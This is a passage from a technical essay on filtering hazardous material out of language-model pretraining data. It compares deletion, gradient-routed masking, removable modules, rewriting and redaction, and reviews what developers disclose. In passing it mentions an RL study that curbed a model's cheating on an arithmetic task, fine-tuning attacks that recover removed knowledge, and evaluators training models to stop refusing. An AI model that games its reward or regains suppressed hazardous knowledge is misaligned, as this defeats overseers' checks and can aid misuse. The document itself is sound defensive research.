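By this measure, deleting documents always has a leakage of 100 percent, because the model learns normally from any documents the filter misses. With selective masking, leakage stayed at or below 2 percent even when 40 percent of the Spanish text had no label. It also fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

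If the same rate applied to the Eastmere method, the main part of the model would learn less from all 20 documents the classifier missed than it normally would from one. That is probably far too optimistic. A hazardous virology paper is much harder to tell from a harmless one than Spanish is from English, so the main part may learn more from the hazardous papers the classifier misses.

Absorption can also help with unwanted behaviour after pretraining. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) nearly eliminated cheating on an arithmetic task, even though their monitor could detect only one of the ways to cheat.

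### The cost to other subjects

*Beyond Data Filtering* tested selective masking more realistically by training a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and trying to remove biology, which made up 3.7 percent of the tokens. It compared masking with two filters and expressed each result as a compute penalty. A penalty of 38 percent means an ordinary model could do equally well with 38 percent less training computation. A negative penalty means the treated model did better.

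| Treatment | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting biology articles | 95–96% | 7% | −10% |
| Deleting related subjects too | 95–96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The filtered models did better on general subjects because they used the freed-up computation to train on more general text. Masking suppressed biology the most, but it left the model worse at everything else than the narrow filter did. Among training checkpoints with equal performance on the related subjects, masking still suppressed biology more than either filter did. Relearning biology took 350 fine-tuning steps after masking, the same as after the broader filter.

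*Memorization Sinks* (2025) reports worse results from a similar method, which used gradient masking to confine repeated passages so that memorized text could be removed. The model was worse than a standard one even before any deletion, and the longer it trained, the more deletion damaged its general performance.

### One training run, several models

If flagged text is confined to a removable part of the model, the developer can keep both the full model and a restricted version with that part deleted. Approved biosecurity researchers could use the full model while everyone else gets the restricted one. If the developer instead removes the flagged documents before training, offering both versions requires a second training run or further training on the removed text.

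The full model is only useful if it has learned the flagged subject well. In the Wikipedia experiment it learned biology poorly, with a penalty of 85 percent even with the removable part in place. The team then enlarged that part and let biology articles update some of the shared parameters. This cut the full model's penalty to 30 percent, which made it more useful to researchers, but it also weakened removal for everyone else. The restricted model's penalty was 88 percent, somewhat below what deleting the articles achieved.

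A removable part of the model may be too small to hold the flagged content. In experiments described in *LACUNA* (2026), models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters failed to memorize planted personal details to a usable degree when the details were confined to 1 or 2 percent of the weights, but succeeded with 5 percent.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended confinement to several subjects at once. Its 800-million-parameter model has separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Each module is a small extra network beside the main one. A developer can switch on any combination of the four modules, which gives 16 versions of the model.

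The model trained on 16 billion tokens of ordinary text and about 40 million for each special subject. With complete labels, it performed about the same as separately filtered models, both on the subjects it was meant to keep and on those it was meant to lose. Training five filtered models would have taken five times the computation. The two methods performed similarly from 50 million to 5 billion parameters in versions that kept virology and lost the other three subjects. With both methods, larger models fell further behind ordinary ones on the subjects they had lost.

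To test the effect of missing labels, Roland and colleagues labelled only half of the training data. An ordinary model needed 60 percent of its training to predict the removed subjects as well as the model with modules did, and 85 percent to match the model trained with deletion. Some of that 60 percent is general skill with language, which no filter would remove, but the result is much weaker than the one for Spanish.

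A simpler option is to train on filtered text and then add a small adapter, a set of extra parameters, for each special subject. Adapters worked about as well as modules when the labels were complete, but no better than deletion when half the labels were missing. Switching on several adapters at once generally made the model worse.

Roland and colleagues' fine-tuning attack used about 0.5 million tokens, whereas O'Brien and colleagues used 305 million. They expect a larger attack to recover some of the knowledge, as it does with filtering. They also don't know whether later training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, would weaken the separation between the modules and the main network.

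### What survives deletion

Deleting the removable part removes only what training stored there. In the 800-million-parameter model, the main network also trained on a random half of the flagged batches, a setting that improves the full model. If 380 flagged documents describe the Eastmere method, the main network would learn directly from about 190 of them in one pass. The virology module is active at the same time and may absorb most of the method, but the experiments measured average performance on whole subjects, so they can't show whether a single rare method remains in the main network after the module is deleted.

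Facts that appear in many places are also hard to confine. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on about 6 million Wikipedia articles and assigned each article its own combination of removable neurons. Switching off an article's neurons removed most of the facts found only in that article. Facts that also appeared in other articles survived, as did facts that a model could infer without the article.

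This would suit a publisher who wants one article removed, but it would not remove a dangerous method described in 400 papers. The developer would have to group those papers under one label before training, as Ghosal and colleagues did with the seven Harry Potter books. Finding the papers would again require a classifier. Removing a group that nobody defined in advance remains an open problem.

When the classifier flags harmless text by mistake, the restricted model loses the knowledge in it, just as it would if the text were deleted. The full model keeps that knowledge, but only people with access to the full model benefit.

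For an open release, the developer has to delete the removable parameters before publishing the model, since anyone who downloads it could otherwise use them. If the developer keeps a full copy for researchers, an attacker could steal it and get a model that has already learned the hazardous material, without having to find the documents or pay for fine-tuning.

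## How should the treatment be matched to the score and the kind of harm?

Most flagged documents are harmless, so a developer usually gains most by checking them again with a more careful classifier. This can keep far more harmless text than downsampling does, while letting through a smaller amount of hazardous text. For documents that fail the second check, the evidence favours deleting dangerous technical knowledge, labelling or rewriting abusive language, and redacting personal data. Developers publish few details about which of these treatments they use.

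### Why check flagged documents twice?

Suppose a corpus has a billion documents, and 0.1 percent of them, or 1 million, are hazardous. A classifier with 95 percent recall flags 950,000 of these and misses 50,000. If its precision is 20 percent, it flags 4.75 million documents in total, of which 3.8 million are harmless.

Deleting everything flagged would remove 0.38 percent of the harmless documents. But the false alarms cluster in the few sciences whose documents most resemble hazardous ones. If half of the false alarms come from a field with 10 million documents, such as microbiology, that field loses 19 percent of its documents.

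A developer could recover some of this text by keeping a random share of the flagged documents, or by having a larger model recheck them all. Suppose the larger model clears 90 percent of the harmless documents and 2 percent of the hazardous ones.

| Treatment of flagged documents | Harmless documents lost | Hazardous documents left |
|---|---|---|
| Delete all | 3,800,000 | 50,000 |
| Keep a random 10 percent | 3,420,000 | 145,000 |
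| Keep a random 90 percent | 380,000 | 905,000 |
| Delete only those that fail the second check | 380,000 | 69,000 |
| The same, with a lower first threshold | 1,881,000 | 29,800 |

A random draw would have to keep 90 percent of everything flagged to save as many harmless documents as the second check does, and it would leave 13 times as many hazardous ones. The last row assumes that a lower threshold raises the first classifier's recall to 99 percent and cuts its precision to 5 percent. That option loses about half as many harmless documents as deleting everything flagged at the original threshold, and it leaves fewer hazardous ones.

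Rereading is cheap because the model produces only a short verdict. If documents average 1,000 tokens, rereading 4.75 million of them would cost about $1,200 with an 8-billion-parameter model and about $10,000 with a 70-billion-parameter model, at the prices used earlier for rewriting.

The accuracy given here for the second check is invented, and a real check can be less accurate. The two-stage filter in *Deep Ignorance* worked well, but the one Chen and colleagues tried was barely better than no filter. A developer therefore has to measure the second classifier on real flagged documents, not on model-written examples.

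A second check also can't preserve the harmless part of a document that does contain a hazard, such as the Eastmere article, because that requires redaction or rewriting.

### What should the labels record?

A single hazard score omits differences that matter for treatment. HarmFormer, the classifier that Mendu and colleagues trained, instead labels each page separately for five kinds of harm, as safe, topical (discussing the harm neutrally) or toxic (promoting it). The table shows how well it detects toxic pages.

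| Kind of harm | Example of a topical page | Example of a toxic page | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | A history of riots | An endorsement of terrorism | 59% | 44% |
| Ideological harm | An article on why people believe the earth is flat | Health disinformation | 64% | 57% |
| Sexual content | Sexual health advice | Graphic exploitation | 92% | 88% |
| Illegal activities | An ethical hacking tutorial | A guide to financial fraud | 77% | 75% |
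| Self-inflicted harm | An addiction recovery programme | Praise of suicide methods | 88% | 88% |

These figures measure agreement with GPT-4 Omni's labels, which are sometimes wrong. On 491 pages that two experts also labelled, GPT-4 Omni identified 79 percent of the toxic pages, and 87 percent of the pages it labelled toxic were toxic.

HarmFormer does worst on hate and violence, where it misses more than half of the toxic pages and 41 percent of its flags are wrong. Its false alarms are mostly reports of harm, so deleting everything it flags would also remove part of the public record of hate crimes.

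In the web corpora that Mendu and colleagues examined, 3.4 to 10.6 percent of pages were topical, meaning they discussed harm, and 2.1 to 4.1 percent were toxic. A filter that can't distinguish the two could delete more discussion of harm than harmful text.

Separate labels also let a developer choose a treatment for each kind of harm. Deleting flagged sexual content loses few harmless pages, because 92 percent of the flags are right. For hate and violence, a second check or a milder treatment makes more sense.

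None of HarmFormer's five categories covers dangerous science, where intent is a poor guide to the hazard. A developer therefore needs to know both whether a document promotes harm and whether someone could follow it to cause harm. An abusive rant meets only the first condition, the Eastmere article only the second, and a fraud guide both.

It also helps to record the classifier's confidence and the location of the hazard, which determines whether redaction is possible. HarmFormer can process at most 1,024 tokens at once, so a developer would have to run it on a long paper in pieces, and the pieces' scores would show roughly where the harmful passage is.

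### When does a milder treatment pay?

A simple calculation shows how the choice depends on the classifier and on the harm. Let p be the probability that a flagged document is hazardous, H the damage from leaving a hazardous document untreated, and V the value of a harmless document. A treatment leaves a share h of the hazard and saves a share s of the value:

Expected loss = p × h × H + (1 − p) × (1 − s) × V

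The first term is the hazard that gets through, and the second is the harmless text that the treatment destroys. For simplicity, the formula leaves out any useful text inside hazardous documents. The table uses the 20 percent precision from the example above, a V of 1, and the assumption that rewriting leaves 10 percent of the hazard and keeps 70 percent of the value.

| Treatment | Loss if H = 10 | Loss if H = 1,000 |
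|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Keep a random 10 percent | 0.92 | 20.72 |
| Rewrite | 0.44 | 20.24 |
| Keep unchanged | 2.00 | 200.00 |

Rewriting is best for the milder harm, and deletion is far better for the serious one. The two work equally well when a hazardous document does 28 times as much damage as a harmless one does good. Nobody can measure this ratio, H, precisely, but it is surely below 28 for an insult and above 28 for a method of making a virus more transmissible.

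A better classifier strengthens the case for deletion because it flags fewer harmless documents that rewriting could save. After the second check in the earlier example, 71 percent of the documents still flagged are hazardous, so p is 0.71. Rewriting then beats deletion only if the damage from a hazardous document is less than about 3 times the benefit from a harmless one.

In this calculation, keeping a random share of the documents is never the best option, because its loss always falls between the loss from deleting everything and the loss from keeping everything. It could be the best option only if a model learned much less than a tenth of the hazard from a tenth of the documents, which might happen below the frequency thresholds described earlier.

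### A policy for three kinds of harm

The following policy is an inference from the experiments described so far, and no one has tested it as a whole. It assumes that two classifiers have scored each document. For personal data, the bands reflect how much of the page consists of private details.

| Kind of harm | Score band | Treatment | Reason | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical knowledge | High: both classifiers flag the document | Delete every copy, in all phases of training | A few dozen papers may be enough to teach a method | Moderate: several experiments, on models of up to 7 billion parameters |
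| Technical knowledge | Middle: the classifiers disagree, or flag only one passage | Redact the passage, or delete the document if the details run all through it | This saves the harmless text | Limited: the main tests removed medicine, not dangerous methods |
| Technical knowledge | Low: technical terms but no sign of a method | Keep, without extra copies or rewrites | Nearly all of it is harmless | Moderate: in *Deep Ignorance*, keeping such text barely weakened the filter |
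| Abusive language | High: the page promotes abuse | Label it, or rewrite it and keep the facts | The model can learn about abuse without learning to write it by default | Moderate for models on a company's servers, weak for open ones |
| Abusive language | Middle: the classifiers disagree | Add a short comment | A needless comment does little damage | Limited |
| Abusive language | Low: the page reports or discusses abuse | Keep | A model should know that such things happen | Limited: no direct training test |
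| Personal data | High: little on the page except private details | Delete | There is little else to save | Weak: an established practice without a direct comparison |
| Personal data | Middle: a few private details | Redact or replace them | The public facts survive | Moderate: tests with invented records |
| Personal data | Low: only public facts about people | Keep | Hiding every name destroys public knowledge | Moderate: the same tests |

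The difference between the first two kinds of harm rests largely on O'Brien and colleagues' hypothesis about knowledge and propensities. Deleting writing about AI did improve the behaviour of base models, so deletion is still a reasonable fallback for abusive language when a developer can't afford labels or rewrites.

For the most dangerous methods, a developer could also delete the middle band of technical documents, since leaving one method in the corpus may do more harm than losing many papers. For less severe hazards, a company that keeps its model on its own servers could instead confine what the model learns from the middle band to a removable part of the model.

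A document can belong in several rows. A leaked laboratory notebook, for example, might contain a dangerous method, its author's home address and insults about a colleague. Such a document should get the strictest treatment that applies, and get it before any step that repeats or rewrites good text.

### Does a lower score mean safer text?

Developers will want to rescore a document after treating it, but a lower hazard score is weak evidence on its own that the treatment worked, because classifiers respond to style as well as content.

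Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) measured this effect in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* They had a model rewrite 100,000 random web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information and change only the presentation, then scored both versions with three quality classifiers. On a scale from 0 to 5, the average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49 with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and from just under 1.2 to about 1.6 with two classifiers from Nemotron-CC.

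At the usual threshold of 3, each classifier rejected between 5 and 7 percent of the pages in their original form but accepted them after the rewrite. Average scores from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose in all 26 subject areas tested, from science to literature. Some rewrites may have been more informative than the originals despite the instructions, but such a consistent rise suggests that the classifiers give higher scores to the style itself. Nemotron-CC also used Wikipedia-style paraphrase on its low-quality pages, so a higher score would have been poor evidence that those pages had improved.

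Part of the problem comes from the labels. Human graders scored 100 pages an average of 0.77 points lower than a Llama model following the same instructions. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had chosen the pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a small test of quality classifiers, built from web pages that are obviously good or bad in quality but might fool a classifier, such as well-written pages on taboo subjects. FineWeb-Edu's classifier ranked a good page above a bad one about 52 percent of the time, where 50 percent is chance. The Beam developers' own classifier did so 91 percent of the time.

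Hazard classifiers could have the opposite bias and score a method lower when it appears in a conversation between a parent and a child, even if every step is still there. The developer can measure this by rewriting a sample of hazardous papers twice in the same style, once without the dangerous details and once with all the facts.

Suppose the average hazard score falls from 0.90 to 0.30 for the safe rewrites and from 0.90 to 0.45 for the rewrites that keep all the content. The change in style then accounts for 0.45 of the 0.60-point fall, or three-quarters of it. Only the remaining 0.15 is evidence that the rewriter removed anything.

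If a developer uses a classifier to guide the rewriter or choose among its outputs, the harmful content that remains will tend to be what that classifier misses. The final check should therefore use a classifier with a different design, trained on labels from a different source. Two classifiers trained on the same model's labels are likely to share many of its mistakes.

### What can someone still learn from the treated text?

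The earlier idea of asking a model hazardous questions about a rewrite is more direct, and it works for any treated text. Experts would write the questions, and the developer would calculate how much of the original document's advantage survives:

Surviving share = (accuracy with treated text − accuracy with no text) / (accuracy with original − accuracy with no text)

If a model answers 30 percent of the questions correctly with no document, 80 percent with the original and 35 percent with the treated version, the surviving share is 5 of the original 50 percentage points gained, or 10 percent. The questions should require written answers rather than multiple choice.

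The test needs a model that understands biology but doesn't already know the answers. If the model scores 78 percent without any document, that leaves almost no room to measure whether the treated text helps. The filtered models from *Deep Ignorance* would suit this test. An expert from a neighbouring field could replace the model on a smaller sample, and might notice that a detail left in the text reveals the method.

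Reviewers need to check a large sample of treated documents. If they check 300 random rewrites and find no failures, they can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. In the opening example, 931,000 hazardous documents fail the second check. Rewriting them all with a 1 percent failure rate would leave a dangerous method intact in 9,310 of them. To bring the limit down to 0.1 percent, reviewers would need to check about 3,000 rewrites and find no failures.

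Checking documents one at a time can still miss a method whose steps survive in different documents. A developer can catch these by listing the facts that make up the method and searching the whole treated corpus for each one. The search should match meaning as well as words, and cover translations, summaries and forum posts. Counting the documents that contain each fact also gives an estimate of how often it will appear in training, without relying on the classifier's average recall.

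Such a search can find hazardous documents that the first classifier missed, which random sampling almost never does. In the example, the 50,000 missed documents are spread among about 995 million unflagged ones, so reviewers would have to read about 20,000 random documents to find one. Another way to estimate recall is to plant a few hundred known hazardous documents, written in varied styles, and count how many the filter catches. The developer then has to remove the ones it missed before training.

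The lists of dangerous facts and questions need the same protection as the deleted documents.

### What do developers disclose?

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually specific detail about downsampling in the data for gpt-oss, a pair of OpenAI models that anyone can download. OpenAI reused the filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards that it had built for GPT-4o, and cut several biology datasets roughly in half.

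Wallace and colleagues tested whether the cut mattered by comparing the larger gpt-oss model with o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained without the cut. They trained both models to stop refusing, so that refusals wouldn't lower the scores. The two models did about equally well on general tests and on biology tests, and the researchers concluded that the cut had no substantial effect.

This comparison of two different models was not a controlled experiment, and the cut covered biology in general, not just hazardous methods. But the result fits the earlier evidence on rare facts. If accuracy falls by about 10 percentage points for every tenfold cut in documents, as it roughly did for BLOOM, halving the documents lowers accuracy by only about 3 points.

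OpenAI's model documentation gives less detail. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says only that the company filtered out "certain harmful data" in the four hazard areas. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) lists more targets, including child sexual abuse material, hateful content and violence, and describes separate efforts to reduce personal information. It also says that most of the effective safety work happens after pretraining, because filtering alone can't deal with harms that depend on context.

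Anthropic says even less, although its researchers published one of the main filtering experiments. In its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports using "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification", but doesn't explain what the classifiers detect or what happens to the documents they flag. Its summary of protections against chemical and biological misuse covers live classifiers, access controls and security for the model's parameters, but doesn't mention filtered training data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful change in the training summary for the next version.

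Reflection, the developer of Beam, postponed filters for individual harms. Beam had the highest score of 13 open models on a test of practical laboratory knowledge about dangerous human pathogens. It answered 61 percent of the questions correctly, and even 31 percent is above the median for expert biologists.

Four other models scored at least 60 percent, so Beam was not an outlier. The lowest score was 48.3 percent, so even gpt-oss-120b, with its hazard filters and reduced biology data, did much better than the typical expert. The test includes answers that a model might have worked out by reasoning, so it can't measure how much each model learned from flagged documents. It does show that open models still have a lot of knowledge about dangerous pathogens despite the filters used so far.

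Beam's training mix also repeats text on science, technology and mathematics about 2.1 times on average, so a hazardous paper left in that part of the corpus would probably have appeared more than once.

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot removed cybersecurity-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training corpus and reinforcement learning tasks, while trying to preserve general coding skill. The model scored 81.0 percent on an internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, versus 90.5 percent for a similar version without these measures. Kimi K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor.

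That is a much smaller reduction than the best filters achieved on hazardous biology questions, though the tests are too different for a direct comparison. One likely reason is that finding flaws in programs takes the same skills as writing and fixing programs. Deleting technical knowledge may therefore work less well for hacking than for laboratory methods. Moonshot's figures also combine two measures, so they don't show how much of the reduction came from the corpus.

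The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI leaves the choice of treatment to developers. It gives filtering and cleaning training data as an example of a safety measure for the most capable models, but doesn't set a required recall or specify when to delete, redact or rewrite documents. The Code's documentation form covers how developers process their data and detect unsuitable sources, such as illegal content. Regulators can request that information, but developers don't have to publish it.
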